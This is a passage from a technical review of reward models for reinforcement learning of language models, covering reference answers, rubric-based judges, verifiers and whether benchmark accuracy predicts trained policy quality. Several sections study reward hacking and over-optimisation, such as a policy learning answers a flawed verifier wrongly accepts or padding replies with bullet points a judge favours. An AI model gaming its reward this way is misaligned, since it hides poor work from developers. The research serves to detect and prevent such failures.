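| Chat | 72.3 | 67.2 | 69.5 | 62.1 |
| Science and technology | 54.8 | 52.4 | 52.4 | 60.7 |
| Coding | 60.5 | 68.4 | 63.2 | 54.0 |
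| Creative writing | 56.6 | 60.5 | 51.3 | 60.5 |
| All 12 categories | 72.4 | 70.6 | 66.7 | 64.5 |

With the reference, Skywork's accuracy fell in eight categories and InternLM2's in nine. Many of these changes could be noise. The multilingual percentages suggest a set of about 26 items, so Skywork's 17-point drop there is about five items, and the opposite changes in coding are three or four items each. The overall averages are steadier, and both fell by about 2 points. They seem to give more weight to larger categories, probably including harmlessness, where the reference made almost no difference to Skywork. If the other 11 categories are weighted equally, Skywork's average fell by 3.5 points.

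InternLM2 gained little from having a good reference answer in its prompt. Even a simple text-embedding comparison with the reference was one point more accurate.

The template probably explains much of this. It made the reference part of a conversation. A system message told the assistant to refer to the "desired output" and then "provide your own unique response", the user's message contained the question and the reference, and the reward model scored the response as the assistant's reply. Scalar models learn from preference data how well a reply serves the conversation before it. That training doesn't teach them to judge the reply by comparing it with part of the conversation. A user who already has a good answer and asks for a unique one might be best served by something different, so closeness to the reference could count against a response. The template was also in English, which may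 have made replies in other languages look out of place.

Dou and colleagues tried only one template, and another wording might do better. But they suggest that these models do better without references, including in PPO runs, because that is closer to how they were trained. Their ablation fits this explanation, since fine-tuning with references led to better policies. Scalar models can therefore use a reference, but only if they are trained to.

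### Judges that follow instructions

A generative judge has an advantage here because its prompt can state what the reference is for. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps in policy training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, in groups of 16 rollouts, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge without any special training. The prompts came from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with grading criteria written by physicians. They used about 3,500 for training and another 1,000 for testing.

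| How the policy learned | HealthBench score, % |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Judge rates the response from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Judge rates the response against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Judge uses a model's rubric, written without the reference | 32.0 |
| Judge uses a model's rubric, written from the reference | 35.9 |
| Judge uses a rubric written by people | 34.8 |

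Adding the reference to a direct rating raised the score by 7.8 points. The policy never saw the reference in that run, so the whole gain came through the judge's ratings. Fine-tuning the policy on expert answers gave the lowest score in the table, which agrees with the results for POLAR's references.

With the rubrics, the reference affects the reward only indirectly. Before training, a language model reads the prompt and the reference and writes a list of 7 to 20 criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, the judge reads the rollout and the criteria, but not the reference, and gives one rating from 1 to 10.

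One of their chemistry examples shows why giving the judge a rubric can work better than giving it the reference itself. The question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and why. The reference is one sentence stating that it dissolves better in ethanol. A judge with only this sentence can check the conclusion but doesn't learn what the explanation should contain. The rubric also has criteria for contrasting a polar with a non-polar solvent and for not treating boric acid as an ionic compound. Much of this added content comes from the knowledge of the model that wrote the rubric.

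The rubric writer's own knowledge can replace part of the reference. When o3-mini wrote the rubrics, the policy scored 32.4 without references and 35.9 with them. When GPT-4o wrote them without references, the policy scored 34.2, about halfway between. Generic criteria, such as whether a response is concise and correct, did much worse in a larger experiment on medicine and science. Rubrics seem to help because they contain information about the particular prompt, which can come from a reference or from a more knowledgeable model.

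HealthBench may exaggerate the advantage of rubrics because it grades answers with rubrics too. In the larger experiment, GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained policies on HealthBench, so they were tested by the same judge they had been trained to satisfy. Neither problem applies to GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, where rubrics had a small lead over rating against a reference. The benefit of adding a reference to direct rating doesn't depend on that lead, though the judge might still favour the kinds of answers it had rewarded in training.

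### What the judge can work out alone

A reference answer to a mathematics problem does little to help a judge that can solve the problem. Aggarwal and colleagues tested this fairly directly in RLLM. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 problems whose answers are hard for a program to check, such as formulas that can be written in many equivalent ways. A generative judge scored each rollout individually, with or without the reference answer. Before training, the policy averaged 35.2 on five competition mathematics benchmarks and scored 15.6 on physics, which tests transfer to another subject.

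| Judge | Mathematics, no reference | Mathematics, with reference | Physics, no reference | Physics, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, prompted | 38.8 | 40.7 | 17.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, prompted | 41.9 | 41.2 | 16.5 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4 | 43.2 | 18.8 | 19.4 |

In the last row, Aggarwal and colleagues trained a separate judge for each format, so neither had to deal with an unfamiliar input.

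The reference seems to have made little difference to any of these policies. It appeared to help the small judge and not the large ones, as one would expect if a large judge can work out the answers, but the evidence for this pattern is weak. One benchmark, HMMT24, accounts for most of the differences in the mathematics averages. All six policies' scores on it match whole numbers of problems out of 30, even though the results are supposed to average 16 attempts at each problem. Without HMMT24, the reference added 0.7 points for the small judge, nothing for the prompted large judge and 0.6 for the trained large judge. On physics, the small judge did worse with the reference and the large ones did better.

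This is surprising because the reference made the judges much more accurate. It raised the prompted 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on held-out responses by 16 points. After training, the judge with references was 92 per cent accurate, about 10 points ahead of the one without. Part of the explanation may be that GRPO only compares rollouts for the same problem. Suppose that a judge without a reference reaches a wrong answer and marks all eight rollouts as incorrect, although three are right. Its accuracy falls, but the rewards are equal, so the policy misses a chance to learn from that group but doesn't learn anything wrong.

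A reference answer also helps little unless the judge can recognise answers equivalent to it. With the same problems and reference answers, a rule-based checker called Math-Verify raised the policy's mathematics score only from 35.2 to 35.7, while the prompted 1.7-billion-parameter judge raised it to 40.7. The checker often fails to recognise a correct formula written in a different form from the reference. In Principia VerifyBench, a set of 168 cases in which the checker and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent, human labels agreed with o3 94 per cent of the time.

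### Removing or replacing the reference

*ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses full worked solutions as references instead of final answers. The method prepares a policy for later training on problems that it almost never solves, where a verifier would give zero to every rollout in most groups. The judge compares the rollout with the solution and scores its progress from 1 to 5, which is converted to a reward between 0 and 1. A rollout that finds the right approach but makes a mistake near the end can receive a higher reward than one that makes no progress.

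To find out how much the judge depended on the solution, they kept the rollouts fixed and changed only the judge and the reference. Their error rate is the average of the share of incorrect rollouts that receive a 4 or 5 and the share of correct rollouts that receive a 3 or less. A judge that gives every rollout the same score has an error rate of 50 per cent.

| Task and judge size | Correct reference | No reference | Reference from another problem |
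|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 0.6B | 48.6 | 48.5 | 47.5 |
| Mathematics, 4B | 17.8 | 39.2 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics, 14B | 18.2 | 38.5 | 50.2 |
| Open-ended science, 4B | 11.4 | 25.2 | 36.7 |
| Open-ended science, 14B | 12.3 | 27.6 | 36.4 |
| Code, 4B | 9.7 | 8.2 | 10.0 |

The smallest judge was close to useless in every condition, so a reference can't make up for a judge's inability to compare two solutions. For the larger judges, a correct reference roughly halved the error rate in mathematics and science. It made no real difference in code, and Xiang and colleagues think this is because the judge mainly traces the program on the example inputs and outputs that come with the problem.

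Without a reference, a larger judge was hardly better than a smaller one, which seems to conflict with the idea that stronger judges need references less. But the standard instructions tell the judge to verify rather than solve, and not to fill in missing steps. These instructions make sense when a reference is available, but may limit the judge when it isn't. Letting the judge solve the problem first would be a fairer test.

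The judge was less accurate with the wrong reference than with none. In mathematics, it did no better than a constant score, although the prompt still contained the problem and the rollout and the judge could have ignored the irrelevant solution. An error rate near 50 per cent could mean either that the judge guessed or that it rejected nearly every rollout for not matching the reference. Guessing would add noise to the training updates, while giving every rollout the same low score would provide no signal.

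Xiang and colleagues' policy experiments compare the complete method with a verifier, and none of them removes or replaces the reference. Training an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge raised its average mathematics score from 15.4 to 31.0 per cent, while training with the verifier raised it to 24.9. In code, the judge raised the score from 36.5 to 41.9 and the verifier raised it to 55.0. These results show that a judge can improve a policy larger than itself if it has a worked solution to compare against. They don't separate the value of the solution from the value of partial credit, because the verifier gave none.

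### A judge that nearly replaced the answer key

The best case for doing without references comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their judge is a language model of 26 billion parameters with a special output layer that gives a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. For each rollout, the question is whether the final answer is correct. The judge writes no reasoning. It answers once with each order of the options, and a program averages the two probabilities to cancel position bias. The reward is then

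r = sigmoid(a · log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

where p is the averaged probability that the answer is correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor fit a and b to 1,024 responses of known correctness, so that answers with a reward of 0.8 should be right about 80 per cent of the time. They then keep both numbers fixed throughout training.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on problems from the MATH data set and changed only the reward. The policy started at 72.2 per cent on MATH-500 and reached 76.8 with the judge and 76.9 with the answer key. Random rewards raised it by only 0.65 points, which rules out that almost any reward would have worked. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the judge's score minus the answer key's runs from −1.8 to 1.5 points, so "matched" here means within about two points.

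The judge had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy and could presumably solve most of these problems itself, so the answer key added little. It may add more when the problems are harder. In a second experiment, Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that the policy usually got wrong. The policy then scored 74.1 per cent on MATH-500 with the judge's rewards and 75.3 per cent with the answer key. The difference isn't statistically significant, but a likely cause is that the judge overestimated how many rollouts were correct. It gave them an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, when only 17 per cent were.

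If the judge had overrated every rollout in a group by the same amount, the error would have cancelled when the advantages were computed. The judge more likely favoured some wrong answers that looked convincing. When all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, scoring them against an answer key gives each a zero and leaves the policy unchanged, but training on the judge's scores makes the most convincing wrong answer more probable.

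The judge was useful on these problems in another role, giving incorrect rollouts partial credit for the steps before their first error. The answer key determined which rollouts were correct. The policy reached 75.7 per cent with this combination, which is too close to 75.3 to count as an improvement. The combination is still sensible, because the key determines correctness where the judge is uncertain, and the judge distinguishes between failures that the key scores the same. Both authors work at FuturixAI, the company that built the judge, so an independent replication would be valuable.

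### A reference as a zero point

In all these experiments, the reference supplied information about the prompt. It can also supply a zero point, a level of quality above which a rollout counts as good. A developer with an ordinary scalar model can get this without putting the reference into the rollout's input at all. The model scores the rollout y and the reference separately, and the reward is

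R(y) = sigmoid(r(y) − r(ref))

For a Bradley-Terry model, this is the estimated probability that the rollout beats the reference, so it stays between 0 and 1 however extreme the raw scores are.

This reward ranks the rollouts in a group in the same order as the scalar model's scores. Subtracting the reference's score preserves the order because that score is the same for every rollout, and the sigmoid preserves it because it is an increasing function. If the scalar model scores a wrong answer higher than a right one, the wrong answer also gets the higher reward, even when the reference contains the right answer, because the model scored y without the reference in its input.

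Only the gaps between the rollouts' rewards change. GRPO would cancel the subtraction of the reference's score, but it can't undo the sigmoid, which squeezes together scores that are far from the reference's. If three rollouts score 1, 2 and 8, their advantages depend on the reference's score as follows.

| Reward | Rollout scoring 1 | Rollout scoring 2 | Rollout scoring 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | −0.86 | −0.54 | 1.40 |
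| Compared with a reference scoring −5 | −1.32 | 0.21 | 1.10 |
| Compared with a reference scoring 1 | −1.19 | −0.06 | 1.25 |
| Compared with a reference scoring 8 | −0.71 | −0.70 | 1.41 |

With a reference score of 1, the rewards are 0.50, 0.73 and 0.999. The best rollout's advantage falls from 1.40 to 1.25, and the middle rollout's rises from clearly negative to almost zero. A very weak reference pushes all three rewards above 0.99, and training then mainly suppresses the worst rollout. A reference as good as the best rollout makes the other two rewards almost indistinguishable, so training mainly reinforces the best rollout. The choice of reference therefore affects what the policy learns, even though it adds no information about which rollout is better.

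With the weakest reference, the rewards differ by less than 0.003. GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies these differences into advantages of ordinary size. Dr. GRPO, which omits this division, would learn almost nothing from the group.

Subtracting the reference's score is more useful outside GRPO. In PPO, it removes an arbitrary offset that the value model would otherwise have to learn. It also gives some meaning to a fixed threshold, such as keeping only rollouts that are more likely than not to beat the reference.

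The upper limit can also slow over-optimisation, particularly with PPO. If the policy finds a trick that raises the raw score from 8 to 30, PPO would normally receive 22 extra points of reward. With a reference score of 1, the sigmoid reward rises by less than 0.001. The limit makes less difference in GRPO, where no advantage in a group of three can exceed about 1.41 even with raw scores. But the limit only removes the incentive to keep raising a score that is already well above the reference. While ordinary rollouts still score near the reference, a rollout that uses the trick gets a higher reward than an equally good one that doesn't, so the trick can still spread. A run with this reward might look healthy for longer but still over-optimise eventually.

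Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibration step has the same limitation. If a is positive, the step changes the gaps between a judge's probabilities but not their order, so the result depends on how well the judge ranked the rollouts before calibration.

When a judge reads the rollout and the reference together, the reference's content can change which rollout scores highest. Developers can check for this by scoring each group of rollouts with and without the reference. If the order within groups changes, the reference is supplying information, which may be right or wrong. If only the spacing between scores changes, the reference is acting as a zero point, and an anchor from the policy itself could serve the same purpose with fewer resources.

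Asking such a judge only whether the rollout or the reference is better wastes some information. Strong models often write the references, and a small policy may lose nearly every comparison with them. If each rollout has a 1 per cent chance of winning, all eight rollouts in a group will lose about 92 per cent of the time, and those groups provide no signal. A graded score against the reference avoids this because it can still separate better rollouts from worse ones when they all lose.

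### When the reference is wrong or too narrow

A reference that answers the right question incorrectly is more common than one from another problem, and it can be worse for training. Suppose that three of eight rollouts give the correct answer and the other five give the same wrong answer as the reference. A judge that scores by agreement with the reference gives the five a reward of 1 and the three a reward of 0. GRPO turns these into advantages of about 0.77 for the wrong rollouts and −1.29 for the correct ones, so training makes the correct answer less likely. An irrelevant reference, which matches none of the rollouts, would more often leave all eight with the same low score.

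Errors of this kind are easy to miss in large collections such as POLAR's, which Dou and colleagues built without human annotators. Average results can be good even when many references are wrong, especially on open-ended prompts, where a reference is rarely simply wrong. Checking references would be most worthwhile for prompts with definite answers. A developer could use a strong judge to assess the references, or look at prompts where most rollouts agree with one another but not with the reference.

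A correct reference can also mislead a judge that treats it as the only good answer. In the strawberry example, POLAR gave an exact copy of the short reference 0.69, but gave −1.34 to a sentence that differed only slightly in wording and had the same content. POLAR at least learned from human rankings which departures from a reference matter. A prompted judge has only its instructions, and ExpRL's judge is told to assess how well a rollout's techniques and strategy match those of the reference solution, so it may give a low score to a rollout that solves the problem by another valid route. This may account for some of the 18 per cent error rate that remained in mathematics with a correct reference, though the published figures don't separate the causes.

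Rubrics limit this kind of damage by breaking the reference into parts. In one version of their method, Gunjal and colleagues have the judge check each criterion separately and compute the reward as

r = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. In a rubric about a patient with severe acidosis, one of the two essential criteria is that the response recommends about 150 units of sodium bicarbonate in the first four hours, the amount in the reference. The weights in this rubric add up to 5.3. A response that justified a different dose but met every other criterion, including those for its calculation and its warning about rapid correction, would score 4.3 / 5.3, or about 0.81. But if the reference's dose were wrong, the rubric would still list it as essential, and nothing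 in the judge's input would show where the requirement came from.

Several references for each prompt would let the judge distinguish the features good answers share from one writer's choices. Dou and colleagues propose this for open-ended tasks, where they expect it to make the rewards less variable. It would multiply the cost of collecting references, and it would help only if the references differed, since answers from the same model may share the same style and mistakes.

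## Whether accuracy on preference benchmarks predicts the trained policy

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a preference benchmark, because training a policy with every candidate would take far longer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) needed about 8 minutes to test a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model on their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*. The reinforcement learning runs that Song and colleagues timed took between 38 and 108 hours.

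### What a preference benchmark measures

A preference benchmark tests whether a reward model ranks fixed responses correctly. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most come with one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model gets a point if it scores the good one highest, which random guessing would do 25 per cent of the time.

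Such a test counts all errors equally, whatever their effect on training. Suppose the scores in the bread example are correct: 0.90 for A, 0.88 for B, 0.86 for C and 0.20 for D. One judge swaps the scores of A and B, and another swaps those of C and D. Each judge orders five of the six pairs correctly, so both have a preference accuracy of 83 per cent. The first judge's error hardly affects GRPO, because A and B only exchange advantages of 0.64 and 0.58. The second judge's error gives D, the wrong explanation, an advantage of 0.51 and gives C an advantage of −1.73.

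Accuracy also doesn't measure the gaps between scores, which affect both GRPO's advantages and the speed of learning. One part of RewardBench 2 does measure them, using 102 prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model does well if the score gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones.

The benchmark's responses come from about 20 models, whereas a group of rollouts comes from one policy and tends to be more uniform. Some of the bad responses also contain errors that a model was told to make. Malik and colleagues found that the factual questions were hardest for reward models when all the wrong answers contained natural mistakes, the kind a policy makes.

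Preference benchmarks also do not measure how well a reward model remains accurate under optimisation. A flaw that affects one test item in a thousand can lower accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But if the flaw raises scores, training can make the responses that trigger it common in the policy's rollouts.

### Choosing among responses and training a policy

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 responses per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its choices on seven other benchmarks was 0.87. The researchers used a fairly weak model to write the responses because stronger models got most of the 16 right, so it mattered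 little which one the reward model picked.

They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks before training. The last two columns of the table average different sets of benchmarks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine that started from Tulu models | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
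| Three poor ones that learned from reversed labels | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Two that started from Tulu but learned only from Skywork preferences | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

The benchmark clearly identified the worst reward models. Among the nine in the first row, however, a gap of 19 points on RewardBench 2 made almost no difference to the policy. Their benchmark scores correlate at about 0.7 with their best-of-16 results but at about −0.25 with their PPO results, which is too weak to mean anything with nine models. Malik and colleagues took the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which may have hidden some differences, since a run that deteriorated later would still be scored at its peak.

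The reward models that started from Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were best at choosing among 16 responses, but training with them produced some of the worst policies. Two comparisons are close to controlled. With the same preference data, learning rate and number of passes, starting from Llama Instruct instead of Tulu raised the benchmark score from about 60 to 69.4 but lowered the trained policy's average from about 60 to 56.4. With a larger mixture of data, the same change raised the benchmark score from 67.9 to 72.9 and lowered the policy's average from 60.4 to 54.5.

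Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Lineage here includes later training as well as the base model, so Tulu and Llama Instruct count as different lineages even though both descend from the pre-trained Llama 3.1 8B. Training data mattered too, since the two Skywork reward models had the right lineage but had learned from different prompts, and they also produced weaker policies.

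The reason for the lineage effect is unclear. The Llama reward models could evidently judge the policy's initial outputs, because the 16 responses in the best-of-16 test came from the same model that PPO started from, so the problem must have arisen as training changed the policy. Reward models tend to favour text from the model they started from, so the Llama ones may have pushed the policy towards a style that didn't suit it. Their scores may also have been on a different scale, which would change the effective strength of PPO's drift penalty. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues reduced β from 0.05 to 0.0325, but testing one other setting isn't enough to rule this out.

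Other benchmarks had the same problem. On the original RewardBench, the five reward models with the wrong lineage or prompts had the five highest scores of the 17, yet each produced a worse policy than any of the nine in the first row. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend using the data and settings behind a high-scoring reward model to train a new one, starting from a model related to one's own policy, instead of downloading the high-scoring model itself.

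### Similar accuracy, different policies

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by training policies with two judges of equal accuracy. One was Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model, and the other was RRM-32B, the specialised judge that also appeared in IRPM's comparison. Both judges wrote out their reasoning and compared two responses at a time. The policy, Qwen3-8B, learned through PPO, and each rollout received a reward of 1 if the judge preferred it to an anchor response from another model and −1 otherwise.

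| Measure | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Accuracy on RewardBench 2, rearranged into pairs | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Accuracy on PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |
| Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
| Correct verdicts with the wrong reasons, PPE-Preference | 36.9% | 62.4% |

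The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge improved its average on eight benchmarks from 53.9 to 59.1, but the performance of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Lai and colleagues attribute the collapse to judgements that were right for the wrong reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but only because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. The verdict counts as correct on a benchmark, but in training the policy can earn the same approval by adding bullet points.

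Gemini 3 Pro wrote a reference explanation for each benchmark pair and checked whether the judge's reasoning contained the decisive point. The share of all pairs for which the judge gave both the correct verdict and matching reasons correlated with the quality of the trained policy at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark. Ordinary accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.37 on HelpSteer3, 0.38 on RewardBench 2 and 0.22 on PPE-Preference.

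These figures cover only seven judges, and one of them, RRM-32B, strongly affects the correlations. Without it, the correlations for accuracy rise to about 0.81, 0.66 and 0.65, compared with 0.90, 0.81 and 0.92 for the stricter measure. Accuracy therefore predicted the results for the other six judges fairly well but did not predict RRM-32B's failure. The published correlations also imply an average of about 54.8 for the policy trained with RRM-32B, slightly above where it started. The policy seems to have lost most of what it had gained earlier in training, unless that average comes from a checkpoint before the worst of the collapse.

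Raising a judge's accuracy didn't necessarily help the policy trained with it. When Lai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge to give correct verdicts, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7 to 89.2 per cent. The policy trained with it averaged 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 of a policy trained with the original judge. A judge also trained to give matching reasons reached almost the same accuracy, 89.8 per cent, and its policy averaged 59.7.

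POLAR's results fit this pattern. Dou and colleagues found that its two sizes had similar preference accuracy, but the larger one trained better policies. For two of the four policies, the difference was only about half a point. The authorship pre-training gives clearer evidence. Versions without it stayed competitive on preference tests but trained weaker policies at both sizes. Perhaps pre-training on text from so many models made the reward model more reliable on unfamiliar outputs, which a test with fixed responses wouldn't measure.

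*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that the more accurate type of judge usually trained the worse policy. All the judges were pairwise and compared short stories. One type wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the other gave only a verdict. A 32-billion-parameter judge called Gold, trained to predict which of two stories received more votes on Reddit, labelled the smaller judges' training data and later rated the policies.

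The policies learned through online DPO, a method that uses pairwise verdicts directly. The policy writes two responses to each prompt, the judge picks one, and the update minimises

−log sigmoid(β · Δ)

Here Δ is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the other, relative to the reference policy. If the judge picks the wrong response, the sign of Δ flips, and the gradient of the loss changes by β times the gradient of Δ. The gradient of Δ differs from pair to pair, so two judges with equal error rates can push the policy in different directions if they err on different pairs.

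At all five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with Gold on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict. When used to train policies, however, the verdict-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The margin was statistically clear in five of the eight, though the intervals don't account for variation between training runs. One kind of judge was trained with GRPO and the other by imitating the labels, so the written reasoning may not be the cause of these differences.

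Even among checkpoints of a single judge, the more accurate one did not always train the better policy. A 4-billion-parameter judge was 79.2 per cent accurate after 250 steps of its own training and 82.3 per cent accurate after 300, but the 250-step checkpoint trained the better policy.

### A verifier test made of disputed cases

Verifiers should be easier to evaluate than judges of quality, because they only have to check a response against a known answer. Aggarwal and colleagues measured how often three verifiers agreed with people about whether two mathematical expressions were equivalent, then used each verifier to train Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on two problem sets. The Principia Collection requires complex answers such as matrices and piecewise functions, while DeepScaleR mostly has numerical ones. Before training, the policy averaged 13.31 across eight benchmarks.

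| Verifier | Agreement with people | Policy after training on Principia | Policy after training on DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, a rule-based checker | 5.95% | 16.30 | 28.67 |
| general-verifier, a specialised 1.5-billion-parameter model | 82.74% | 9.54 | 29.93 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose model | 95.24% | 31.80 | 30.45 |

These agreement rates come from Principia VerifyBench, which consists entirely of cases on which Math-Verify and o3 had disagreed, so they don't measure accuracy on ordinary answers. Aggarwal and colleagues drew 100 cases that only Math-Verify accepted and 100 that only o3 accepted, then kept the 168 on which two human annotators gave the same verdict. Exactly one of the two verifiers had to be right in each case, so a high score for o3 meant a low score for Math-Verify. The benchmark leaves out easy cases that both would have judged correctly, which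 helps explain how the verifier with the lowest agreement still improved the policy.

The difference between the other two verifiers is more informative. They recognised nearly the same share of equivalent answers, 93 per cent for general-verifier and 92 for GPT-OSS-120B. But the published precision figures imply that 14 of the 83 answers general-verifier accepted were wrong, compared with 2 of 71 for GPT-OSS-120B. Rejecting a right answer wastes some training signal, while accepting a wrong one gives the policy an error to exploit. After training with general-verifier, the policy's score on the 2024 AIME competition fell from 12.5 to 0.42. A drop that large suggests the policy learned to produce answers the verifier wrongly accepted, rather than learning slowly from noisy rewards.

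The choice of verifier mattered far less with DeepScaleR, where all three policies finished within 1.8 points of one another. Most DeepScaleR answers are simple numbers, which even a weak verifier can usually check. Researchers therefore need to measure a verifier's accuracy on the kind of problem the policy will train on.

GPT-OSS-120B also generated the reference answers for Principia, by majority vote over eight attempts. This may have given it an extra advantage by making it better at recognising those answers, but this effect probably can't explain a 22-point gap.

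### Over-optimisation and the choice of checkpoint

An over-optimisation curve plots two ratings of the policy during training, one from the judge that supplies the reward and one from a separate judge. Both usually rise at first, and over-optimisation begins when they diverge. Accuracy on fixed responses can't show when this will happen.

In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, a 4-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning was used to train a policy of the same size. Between steps 320 and 460, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808.3 to 1971.5, while Gold's fell from 802.8 to 501.5. These are Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. The two scales are separate, so only changes within each are meaningful. Based on these changes, the training judge would be expected to prefer the later policy's story to the earlier one's about 72 per cent of the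 time, and Gold only about 15 per cent.

Whether training the judge was worthwhile therefore depends on when the two policies are compared. Raychev and colleagues also trained a policy with the off-the-shelf version of the same judge, and Gold rated the two policies as follows.

| Point of comparison | Policy with the trained judge | Policy with the off-the-shelf judge |
|---|---|---|
| Each policy's peak | 802.8 | 542.3 |
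| Step 450 | 577.1 | 414.3 |
| Step 460 | 501.5 | 542.3 |

The trained judge is far ahead at the peaks and at step 450, but behind ten steps later. The second policy's rating rose by 128 points in those ten steps, so much of the reversal could be noise. Comparing peaks, however, favours runs with noisier ratings and requires a separate judge to find the peak.

The turning point also depended on the policy. With the same type of 4-billion-parameter judge, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters were still near their peak ratings at the end of the run. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. The judge's accuracy on fixed stories was the same in all four runs, so it couldn't have predicted these differences.

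In online DPO, a higher β limits drift by keeping the policy closer to the reference policy. In a separate set of runs with a judge that gave only verdicts, Gold's peak rating stayed below 380 with β at 0.1 but exceeded 1,100 with β at 0.002. Those runs were fairly short, so over-optimisation might still have appeared later, but the highest penalty clearly reduced quality more than it protected it.

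Gold's ratings are not an independent measure of good writing. Gold labelled the smaller judges' training data, belonged to the same model family and gave verdicts without reasoning, so its ratings may be biased towards policies trained by similar judges. When a different Qwen model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the story from the policy trained with a verdict-only judge in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive. One highly rated policy began 94 per cent of its stories with the same line, so Gold itself may have failed to detect some over-optimisation.

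### What accuracy can say about an input format

A benchmark can show that a format helps a judge rank fixed responses if the same model is tested in both formats. PaTaRM, for example, is more accurate with two responses in its input. Such a gain should carry over fairly well to best-of-N sampling, where the reward model does almost the same task. Very low accuracy is also a good reason to reject a judge in any format.

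Published scores often don't allow even this comparison. Malik and colleagues tested generative judges on RewardBench 2 both by having them rate each response separately (pointwise) and by having them choose among all four (listwise). They reported each judge's higher score, so the main ranking mixes pointwise and listwise results.

The same accuracy figure also means something different for each format in reinforcement learning. A pointwise judge's scores can go straight into GRPO, so a benchmark tests roughly the quantity that training uses. A pairwise judge's verdicts must first be converted into rewards, which can discard distinctions that the benchmark tested. In Lai and colleagues' set-up, two rollouts that both beat the anchor each earn a reward of 1, even if the judge could easily tell which was better. For a related reason, RRC's generative judge lost nearly all of its ranking advantage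 in policy training until win counts replaced verdict probabilities.

Accuracy is even harder to compare when one judge's input includes a reference output, because that judge has information the others lack. In RLLM's mathematics experiment, giving the larger judge a reference answer made it much more accurate but hardly changed the trained policy. A lead of a few points on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one format will train a better policy than another.

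## Choosing fair conditions for comparing reward models

A fair comparison of reward models requires different conditions depending on the question it is meant to answer. A developer about to train a policy wants to know which finished reward model to use. A researcher may want to know what an input format contributes, regardless of which model uses it. Anyone who has to pay for reference outputs wants to know how much the information in them adds.

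| Question | What to keep equal | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which finished reward model works best? | Policy, training prompts, computing budget, effort spent on tuning | Everything else, with each model in the conditions that suit it |
| What does the input format contribute? | The above, plus the base model, training texts and labels | What the judge reads, and the instructions that go with it |
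| What does the reference's information add? | The above, plus the judge's weights and template | The reference, which is good, missing or irrelevant |

### POLAR's rule for its rivals

Dou and colleagues compared POLAR with five reward models that were not built to read references. They tried each model with and without references and reported the better result, both in the preference tests and in PPO training. In PPO, scoring without references consistently worked better, so all the published policies for these five models were trained that way.

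The rule keeps an unfamiliar prompt from making a good reward model among the five look bad. It also gives the five models a slight advantage, because the better of two noisy results tends to be too high. With about 3,000 test questions and an accuracy near 70 per cent, the standard error is about 0.8 points, so picking the better of two equally good settings would add at most about half a point.

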